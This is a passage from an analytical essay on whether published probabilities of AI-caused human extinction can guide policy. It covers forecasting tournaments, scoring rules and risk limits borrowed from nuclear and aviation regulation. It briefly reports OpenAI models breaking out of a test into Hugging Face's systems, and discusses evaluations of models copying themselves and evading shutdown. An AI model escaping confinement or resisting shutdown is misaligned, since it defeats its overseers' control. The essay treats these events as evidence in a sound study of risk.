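Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks this demands too much. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he divides extinction into parts that do have precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, which bears on whether AI could surpass humans more generally. Existing systems sometimes defeat their designers' purposes, as when one designed to sort data quickly deleted it instead. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

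Tokson gives no figures for the three probabilities. If each could reasonably be anything from 5% to 50%, their product could be anything from 0.0125% to 12.5%, a range that includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. His precedents are a good answer to the claim that history is no guide at all, but they don't help much in choosing between the published estimates.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from almost zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found speculation rather than quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipes out humanity by accident. In another, AI looks for resources in space and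 leaves the Earth alone. They see no reason to trust these hunches over anyone else's. Even a better model wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that the model is wrong, which can't be calculated from the model itself.

### Why a good record doesn't settle it

A good track record can justify trusting a forecaster who doesn't explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this doesn't work for very unlikely events.

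Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F reports them exactly, but G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, and so overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the higher score.

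The scoring rule here is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

1. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. For the other 99, F and G report exactly what they know and neither has an advantage.
2. On the remaining event, G loses very little. If the event doesn't happen, G has given 99% to the right outcome and F slightly more, a difference of at most about 0.01 points. If it does happen, G scores better than F. On average, G is behind by about 0.0025 points.
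3. Spread over all the events, that is a gap of 0.000025 points per forecast.
4. Luck moves the score on a single event by about 0.3 points, by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes roughly 160 million forecasts to bring 0.3 down to 0.000025.

In general, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability G will report. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it grows as 1/ε⁶, so an ε of 1% requires about a trillion forecasts.

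The figure of a hundred million applies only if F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, chance would affect both scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 events would be enough. If every event on the shared list had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". A patient organiser could set hundreds of questions about rare events and count how many happened. If a forecaster gave 0.38% to each of 790 unrelated events and that figure were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none occurred.

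But nobody can find 790 events that resemble extinction by AI, and the tournament had only 172 questions in all. A forecaster who did well on rare earthquakes or rare election results would have shown skill at predicting rare events in general, but that skill might not extend to superintelligence. The lack of a reference class is a more serious problem for the estimates than the arithmetic of scoring.

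The tournament's organisers tried to avoid the long wait for an outcome by rewarding participants who predicted one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method produced good forecasts about Covid policies. They worry that for AI it encourages groupthink, especially now that the 2022 medians are public. In a second tournament, 0.38% would be about the best starting point for a participant trying to predict the others' forecasts, so a second median near 0.38% would add little evidence.

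### Reasons for inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published figures are more likely to be too high than too low. They argue that people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The second point is a weak explanation for the superforecasters' figure, since only 9% had ever attended an effective altruism meetup.

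They also point out that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so forecasters may find it safer to report the upper end of their range. Strictly, they get the best expected score by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. But a cost-benefit calculation also needs the mean, so 0.5% would be the right number for a government relying on this forecaster to use.

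They did not discuss possible underestimation in their essay because the people calling for restrictions in 2024 relied on high estimates and so had to justify them. In a footnote, they added that underestimation would deserve equal scrutiny if people in "some strange future world" argued for restrictive policies on the basis of low estimates. Anyone who now argues for such policies on the basis of the 0.38% estimate meets that condition.

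### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what governments might do with the estimates. They see the reasoning of Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is rational even if God's existence is very unlikely because wrongly disbelieving brings an infinite loss, in some arguments about extinction. People who make these arguments count every human who might ever be born as a victim, so preventing extinction becomes everyone's top priority at almost any probability. Even if only the billions of people now alive count, a 1% risk appears to justify drastic policies such as stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it extremely unwise to make such large decisions on so little evidence.

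The comparison with Pascal fits an estimate of one in a trillion much better than it fits the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, or about one in 260. Multiplying 0.38% by 8.3 billion people involves no infinities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves do not seem to consider such a probability negligible. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times too high for the label. A thousandth of 15% is 0.015%, far below the superforecasters' median.

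Their concern about drastic policies applies even if the stakes are finite. How accurate an estimate a government needs depends on the policy. In the previous section's example, the audit programme was worth its cost at any probability above one in 83,000, so it would still be worthwhile if the 0.38% estimate were 300 times too high. The slowdown broke even at 1.2%, so it would become worthwhile if the estimate were too low by a little more than a factor of three. Expert answers vary too widely for anyone to promise accuracy within a factor of three.

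Carissa Véliz, a University of Oxford philosopher who recently wrote a book on prediction, takes the wide range of estimates as evidence that they are unreliable. In a passage from the book quoted in The Irish Times, she writes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", which suggests that they contain little information about the world. She told the newspaper that predictions are also partly wishful, since what people want affects what they expect. But the wide range shows only that most of the predictions must be wrong, not that all of them are. Véliz herself doesn't treat every guess as equally bad, since she thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth than more worried forecasters.

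She also thinks the forecasts do harm. People who panic may freeze, or hand power to those who promise to keep them safe, including the companies creating the danger. This would be a concern even if the forecasts were accurate. It is a reason for officials to be careful about how they discuss a probability in public, but less of a reason for them to leave it out of their own calculations.

### Evidence that the low estimates are too high

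The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates and found that the form of the question greatly affected the answers. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for the risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million. (Some retellings give the 1-in-30-million figure for all causes.)

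The organisers introduced odds and examples at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. Percentages may push people towards answers between 1 and 99, while a list of examples ending with the odds of a newborn becoming president may push them towards one in many millions. Neither median looks like a settled belief, because many respondents probably wanted to say that extinction was possible but very unlikely and wrote whatever number seemed to mean that on the scale they were given.

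Superforecasters and AI experts did not answer the odds version. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and among experts, most of whom already had views on the subject. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter. The superforecasters' annual rate of 4.9 in 100,000 is only about 49 times the British lower limit for a member of the public, below which a regulator would usually ask for no further reduction in the risk. If the percentage format had inflated their answers fiftyfold, the corrected rate would fall below that limit. A fiftyfold effect would be 12,000 times smaller than the one the organisers found in the public's answers about AI.

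Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, acknowledges this weakness. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. He adds that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The institute has been working on better methods, but listed them as still to come when it published its results on the tournament's accuracy in 2025. Repeating the odds experiment on superforecasters would be cheap, and might show better than further debate whether the 0.38% estimate is meaningful.

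### Evidence that they are too low

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the forecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
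| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models helped with all four, so this is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they don't seem to have a general bias against new technology. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

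Underestimating the speed of AI progress could make an extinction estimate too low, but perhaps by less than one would expect. The superforecasters' medians imply a chance of extinction of about 1.5 in 100,000 a year in the two decades before 2050 and 7 in 100,000 a year after that. If they were right about how dangerous advanced AI would be but expected it twenty years too late, and the higher rate applies every year from 2031, the risk by 2100 rises from 0.38% to about 0.49%, and the risk by 2050 rises from 0.03% to about 0.14%. On these assumptions, faster progress is mainly a reason to act sooner. A superforecaster who also misjudged how hard AI is to control might need to raise the estimate far more, but scores on a mathematics test can't show whether that happened.

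The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So no one can dismiss either the high or the low estimates as the work of bad forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who did trust these figures should prefer the forecasting specialists to the AI experts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, which gives that advice little support.

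Neither group did much better than crude methods. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Those rules benefited from the many questions about quantities that change slowly and about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is some reason to prefer 0.38% to any one superforecaster's answer. But a median doesn't remove an error that most of the group share, as the questions about AI progress showed.

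Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on the economy, because people can check those within a few years. The institute discovered the errors about mathematics in three years, but until then a government relying on the superforecasters would have thought it very unlikely that AI would win Olympiad gold by mid-2025. Milestones that are easy to check may also be too narrow to matter. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams, which they think doesn't even show whether AI will replace workers.

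### What would change the sceptics' minds

In their 2023 project with sceptics and worried experts, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what evidence would change each side's views. They found that the sceptics were generally unpersuaded by theoretical arguments with many steps but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The questions that mattered most to the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways, while the worried experts cared more about progress in alignment research. Most measures of AI's abilities, and its near-term effects on the economy, would have done little to change either group's views.

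One of the strongest tests was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to turn it off. Karger says the sceptics gave this roughly a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, which would take it above the British upper limit for risk to a member of the public. If it did not happen, to be consistent they would have to lower the 0.1% estimate only to about 0.09%.

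Because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely, neither side expected the answer to bring their estimates much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would narrow the gap between the median pair of a sceptic and a worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. Both groups said that seeing their peers change their minds would also influence them. A group's estimates can therefore move together without much new evidence, even though it is reasonable to learn from people one trusts.

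The incidents of 2026 supplied at least some of the evidence that the sceptics had asked for. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, which showed that AI systems could escape their developers' confinement in practice. But the sceptics' question also required an evaluator to find that a model could copy itself and avoid being turned off. A breach of one company's computers is also far less serious than a threat to humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

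It is unclear whether any of the eleven sceptics has since raised an estimate. They took part under aliases, so outsiders would struggle to recognise a change of mind. Other people have raised theirs. The commentator Liam Robins, for example, reports in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) that his estimate rose from 3.38% in little more than a year. But he is not known to have been one of the eleven, and even his earlier figure was well above what counts as a low estimate.

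### Forecasts that already assume precautions

A low forecast may also mean that the forecaster expects people to prevent the disaster. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will adopt rules that remove 90% of the risk. If *P*₀ is the risk without the rules, the overall forecast is

*P* = *P*₀ × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28 × *P*₀.

A forecast of 0.38% that assumes the rules then implies a risk of about 1.4% without them, which is above the British upper limit of 0.78%. Another forecaster might expect no rules and give 0.38% because AI seems fairly safe. Both publish the same number, but the first forecaster would strongly object if a government cited it as a reason to drop the rules.

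Like these invented forecasters, the real sceptics and worried experts in 2023 disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. This was one of their main disagreements, so part of the gap between 0.12% and 20% comes from different views about governments and companies rather than about the technology itself.

Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor first published their essay, thinks this makes the probabilities useless. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For asteroids, it can start from the risk if people do nothing. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but they would still need to keep doing that work. Climate policy has a similar starting point, because companies have little incentive of their own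 to cut emissions. In Sharpe's view, AI has no such starting point, because there is no AI and no risk without human activity, and developers already try to make their systems controllable to give customers products that follow instructions.

His objection is sound as a criticism of using one headline number, but a government doesn't need to imagine AI development without any safety work. To judge an audit programme, it needs to compare the risk with and without the audits, assuming companies do whatever they would have done anyway. Forecasters could estimate both, and Karger says the institute hopes to study people's expectations about which policies would work. These estimates would still be guesses, with all the weaknesses of the existing ones, but they would be more relevant to the government's decision.

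A low estimate can't show that precautions are unnecessary or that new ones are needed. The forecaster may be counting on companies' ordinary efforts to build products that work, in which case more rules might add very little.

### Acting without a reliable probability

Governments often regulate things whose risks they can't calculate. Tokson gives climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples, though he concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that controversial beliefs can't justify limits on freedom. He argues that if courts took that principle seriously, it would invalidate much of existing law.

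Tokson recommends a rule called *maximin* for cases like this, where the probabilities are uncertain and the possible harm is catastrophic. A government that follows it chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. But if regulation would make human extinction less likely without ruling it out, the worst outcome is the same with or without regulation, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The argument for regulation then depends on the claim that it makes extinction less likely, which is a claim about probabilities.

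The rule also needs a way to decide which catastrophes to consider, or a government would have to plan for alien invasions. Tokson limits it to risks that are "nontrivial". As evidence that AI qualifies, he cites a survey in which, as he describes it, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. Someone who believes only the superforecasters could ask whether 0.38% is trivial, and maximin provides no way to decide. The same doubt arises in a different dispute. The statistician Nassim Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" and urged people to prepare for extreme events instead of trying to predict them. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply to them, questions whether anyone can justify extreme precautions without at least a tacit judgement of how probable the events are.

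So a government doesn't need a precise probability, but it probably needs a rough one. This concedes less to Narayanan and Kapoor than it seems to, because a rough probability is enough for some decisions. An official who is sure only that the risk exceeds one in 83,000 knows enough to approve the audit programme in the earlier example, if its assumed costs and effects are right. The official would still have to defend that lower bound, and the wording experiment shows how hard that could be.

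Unreliable estimates don't justify inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, one reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal that governments choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but wanted those policies to be good ones if the danger is high too. Better cybersecurity, for example, is worth having even if there is no risk of extinction, but could be far from enough if the risk is 20%.

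## Whether limits made for nuclear plants and aircraft apply to AI

Even if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were exactly right, governments might have good reasons not to treat AI like a nuclear plant that posed the same risk. The estimate falls between the British upper and lower limits for risk to a member of the public, but officials chose those limits with other hazards in mind. In an essay on human extinction, Beckstead, Singer and Wage write that no sane person would ignore a one in 1,000 risk of a meltdown because it was small, and that people should likewise reduce a small risk of extinction if the cost is acceptable. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a low estimate altogether, but it doesn't show that regulators should use the same threshold for AI as for reactors.

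Koessler and colleagues reviewed several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, which may be why a limit of one in a million a year for one person's risk of death is so common. Applying another industry's limit to AI is therefore not illegitimate in itself, but AI differs from reactors and aircraft in ways that could make a borrowed limit too strict or too lenient.

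### One plant or a whole technology

The British nuclear limits apply to one site and the American aviation limit to an hour of flight, while the superforecasters' estimate covers every AI system built before 2100. A whole technology will usually look more dangerous than one of its machines. If each of the world's roughly 400 power reactors just met the British lower limit of one in ten million a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people, the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world would be about 4 in 100,000 a year. That is close to the superforecasters' average of 4.9 in 100,000 a year for AI extinction.

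US rules for rocket launches show how a regulator can adjust for this. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, roughly the sum of the old limits. By the same reasoning, a limit for all of AI should be looser than a limit for one company's model.

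This objection is much weaker against limits on one person's risk. Someone who lives beside one of the world's 400 reactors is far from most of the others, so that person doesn't bear the combined risk of all 400. The American nuclear limit for individuals therefore considers only people within a mile of the plant. But everyone on Earth would be exposed to every dangerous AI system. If ten equally dangerous developers together had to stay within the British upper limit of one in 10,000 a year, each could impose a risk of at most one in 100,000, which is a stricter limit than a reactor operator faces.

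The estimates are also made differently. Nuclear engineers trace a possible accident back to the failures that could cause it, follow each initial failure forward to its consequences, and combine the probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to adapt these methods to AI, including nine models of cyberattacks. It describes the work as immature compared with other industries and notes that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. When a reactor exceeds its limit, engineers can use their calculation to find which component contributes most to the risk, but an AI developer can't use the 0.38% estimate to find what to fix.

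An advocate of action could reply that if nobody can calculate a risk properly, regulators should leave a larger margin for error. The superforecasters' rate is about half the British upper limit for a member of the public, so it would fail any test that required a safety margin of more than about two. If regulators required estimates to be at least ten times below the limit, the rate would be about five times too high. But a safety margin only protects against underestimates, and the wording of the tournament's questions may have inflated the superforecasters' answers.

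### Benefits and consent

People accept some risks because they chose them or because they get something in return. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much choice and benefit affect the risk people accept. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its dangers through trial and error. If so, accident records should show how much risk people will accept.

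Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote Starr's main results. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so if the benefit doubled, people would accept about eight times the risk.

Extinction by AI would be an involuntary risk for nearly everyone. Dividing the British upper limit for workers, one in 1,000 a year, by Starr's factor of 1,000 gives a limit of one in a million a year for an imposed risk. The superforecasters' rate is 49 times that limit. But British regulators set the public's upper limit only ten times lower than the workers', at one in 10,000 a year, and the superforecasters' rate is below that. So whether the risk from AI exceeds the upper limit depends on how much stricter the limit should be for risks people haven't consented to.

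Starr's data can't settle this. Otway and Cohen reanalyzed his figures and found that his curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. When they refitted the curve without it, the acceptable risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. For voluntary activities, they found a power of 1.8. The two curves cross, so there is no fixed ratio between the voluntary and involuntary risks that people accept.

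The third power also came from Starr's comparison of miners' wages with their accident rates. Otway and Cohen pointed out that miners would earn most of their wages even if the work were safe. After they subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary labour, the relationship between wages and accident rates was close to a straight line.

These differences would greatly change a limit for AI. If AI were ten times as beneficial as an existing technology, the acceptable risk would be ten times as high under the straight line, 63 times as high under the power of 1.8, 1,000 times as high under Starr's third power and a million times as high under the sixth power. Otway and Cohen still thought that people's control over a risk and their ability to avoid it probably mattered a great deal. Starr was probably right that benefits and consent affect what people accept, but nobody can use his numbers to calculate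 an acceptable risk of extinction.

AI could also prevent deaths from other causes, a benefit that is easier to compare with the risk of extinction because both can be measured in deaths. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. AI would have to prevent about one in 150 of those deaths to offset the superforecasters' estimate of the average annual risk of extinction, or about one in 19 to offset the AI experts' median estimate of 3% by 2100.

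Medical regulators make this kind of trade-off when they approve a drug that occasionally kills patients but saves many more. Under the British limits, benefits don't usually justify a risk above the upper limit. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a medicine therefore has a reason to reject those limits, even if they accept the 0.38% estimate.

But a patient can refuse a drug, and AI would not benefit everyone equally. To break even at the superforecasters' average rate, a young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying this year would need AI to remove about 5% of that risk, while an elderly person with a 5% chance would need it to remove only 0.1% of theirs. The young adult might reasonably object to taking the same risk for a much smaller gain.

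The AI systems that save lives may also be different from the ones that threaten them. If specialised medical systems could prevent most of the deaths, a developer could count only the additional lives saved by superintelligence as a benefit of building it. At an estimated risk of 0.38%, that number would not have to be large to outweigh the risk, so an opponent of strict limits could still have a strong case if superintelligence were likely to produce major medical advances.

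### When everyone dies together

This comparison of deaths treats extinction as though its victims died separately. A limit on individual risk may therefore be too lenient for AI, but regulators disagree widely about how strict the limits for accidents with many deaths should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a risk of one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, while under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, a risk of one in a billion is. The superforecasters' rate for extinction is about half the British figure and 49,000 times the Swiss one.

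A few people have proposed limits for global catastrophe itself. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been above three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation produced this number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made up the number and that it was far too high. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton considered such a risk roughly acceptable in wartime.

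Kent wrote because physicists had faced a similar question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that it would produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could start a reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. From this they calculated upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year life, which ranged from about two in ten billion to one in 10,000 depending on their assumptions. They first described even the one in 10,000 bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such assurances after Kent criticised them.

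A second group used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the risk below two in 100 million. Kent multiplied that bound by a population of six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. Few people would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. He concluded that, even without counting future generations, the risk should be no more than about one in 10^15 a year to match existing policy on radiation. That limit equals one expected death roughly every 170,000 years.

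In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) takes future generations into account and arrives at a much stricter limit. The table compares these limits with Stuart Russell's.

| Proposed by | Highest acceptable risk | What the limit considers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compton, as reported in 1959 | 3 in a million for the bomb tests | The wartime need for the bomb |
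| Russell | 1 in 100 million a year | Background risks such as asteroids |
| Kent | about 1 in 10^15 a year | Policy on radiation |
| Tonn | 1 in 10^20 or less | Obligations to future generations |

Compton's limit is the most lenient, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than 1,000 times higher. The 2023 sceptics' median of 0.12% is 400 times higher than the limit, although the least worried sceptic's estimate of one in a million is below it. Anyone who accepts any of these limits therefore doesn't need to settle whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are right, because both groups' medians are far too high. People who accept the calculations by Jones or Bostrom, which allow a one-time risk of about 2% or more in return for large benefits, would disagree.

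The collider also shows why a limit such as Kent's would be hard to use. Neither group's evidence from space could prove that the risk was as low as one in 10^15. The first group ultimately relied on theoretical arguments that killer strangelets could not exist or that the collider could not make them. AI developers have no comparable theory for ruling out a catastrophe, so a regulator who adopted Kent's limit would have to forbid advanced AI until they had one.

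### The same comparison applied to nuclear war

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074%, or about 0.95 in 100,000 a year. This is nearly ten times the British lower limit for a member of the public. Their 0.01% estimate for extinction through engineered pathogens is also slightly above that limit. Governments still keep nuclear weapons, so a critic could ask why exceeding a limit should require action on AI but not on nuclear war.

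British rules would put the nuclear estimate in the tolerable region, which would mean that governments should do more to prevent accidental launches and keep crises from escalating, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many people already believe that. The comparison would refute the argument about AI only if it led to an absurd conclusion, such as that one country must disarm immediately even if that made war more likely. Since it doesn't, an advocate of action on AI can accept that governments neglect nuclear risk too.

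But the comparison with nuclear weapons does weaken the claim that society acts on risks of a certain size, because society has no single limit for every danger. Regulators apply limits to activities they can license, inspect and stop, while governments decide about nuclear weapons for military and political reasons. An advocate who says that AI exceeds "the risk society accepts" is choosing to compare it with civilian industries rather than nuclear deterrence.

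People have tolerated nuclear deterrence for about 80 years, but that is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. Someone could use Starr's method to argue from this record that deterrence is the better comparison, but the method assumes that society corrects its mistakes after accidents, and nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. Most people also never saw an estimate of the risk.

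Nuclear weapons also resemble the old waste stores that British inspectors are patient with, since they already exist and no country can easily remove the danger alone. The AI systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so a government could reasonably set a stricter limit for building them than for keeping nuclear weapons.

If Grilo's far lower estimate for nuclear war is right, the comparison no longer holds, but there is also less reason to trust the superforecasters on AI.

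A government that knows a risk is too high must still decide what to do. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, found little research on which actions society should take if estimates of extinction risk exceed an acceptable limit. Governments have no agreed responses for AI comparable to a factory inspector's established options, such as requiring a repair or closing the plant.

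### Limits designed for AI

A regulator could write new limits for AI instead of borrowing them. Koessler and colleagues think it should probably weigh AI's harms and benefits directly, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. Maritime regulators did something similar when they estimated aviation's benefit to society per death and applied that ratio to ships. They measured aviation's benefits by company revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI because a major scientific discovery might earn its developer very little.

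For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, so an uncertain estimate would not automatically stop a project. If a model exceeded a limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to block the release. It might also have to run more tests, possibly with outside evaluators.

Koessler and colleagues also recommend that companies use risk limits to set capability thresholds. In an invented example, a regulator allows a model to add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of a major biological attack. If there is a 1% chance each year that a capable group attempts one, the model may raise the group's chance of success by at most one percentage point. The company could then work out which test results would indicate that much help, and require stronger protections before any model reached them. If the 1%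 estimate were wrong, the threshold would be too high or too low, which is one reason they are cautious.

A limit on estimated risk would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the final estimate. Regulators might still have to make their own estimates.

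Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are less willing to rely on probabilities. They deliberately give no definitive likelihoods, and note that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may span a wide range of plausible values. Their recommendations, from the University of California, Berkeley, combine estimates with qualitative judgements and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, chosen by people from many backgrounds. Their concerns extend well beyond extinction, and the possible intolerable risks they list include large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

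Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want to keep existing safety limits and are especially concerned about language models in military systems and critical infrastructure. They think people in the AI industry and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards. They note that Starr developed his approach during an actual nuclear arms race and still thought that democratic societies should decide how much risk to accept, while technologists should only measure it.

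Khlaaf and Myers West thus defend nuclear-style limits but distrust the estimates that advocates want to compare with those limits. Under their approach, a model that helped to run a reactor would have to meet the reactor's safety standards, and nobody would need a p(doom) to enforce them. A company also couldn't excuse a dangerous system by arguing that humans make mistakes too, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But the approach works less well for models that haven't been given a particular use, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems while still being tested.

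### What companies and the EU require

AI companies often judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. This is sensible for some dangers. If criminals can already carry out a cyberattack without AI, a regulator needs to know how much easier the model makes it. But Ziosi and colleagues report that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that the total risk could rise gradually without anyone noticing.

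Suppose a company may release any model that raises the annual risk of catastrophe by no more than 10% compared with its predecessor. If the first model's risk is one in a million, the 20th model after it could pass this test with nearly seven times the first model's risk, and the 49th could pass with a risk above one in 10,000. Comparing a model with competitors' models creates a similar problem, because each company could excuse its own risk by pointing to the others.

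Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but not for new ones such as a system escaping human control. They also want companies to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 10% increase means little unless people know the original risk. The superforecasters' estimate covers the total risk of extinction from AI, so it avoids the shifting baseline but can't be used to tell how much of that risk comes from one company's next model.

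Companies also tend to assess each danger separately. If a regulator allowed an annual risk of one in 10,000 from each of five independent dangers, a model could meet every limit and still carry a total risk of about one in 2,000 a year. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks often don't explain how to combine such risks, or only imply a method.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for problems such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities, or users who get round its protections. But the code doesn't require a numerical probability. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a company can describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or combine an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. The code's example of a numerical estimate uses "X-Y%"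 instead of numbers.

AI companies' frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which identify abilities that could lead to serious harm but generally don't specify how likely that harm is. Many companies also leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires. According to Ziosi and colleagues, crossing one of Meta's thresholds can stop a model's release or development, while crossing one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's triggers particular safety and security measures.

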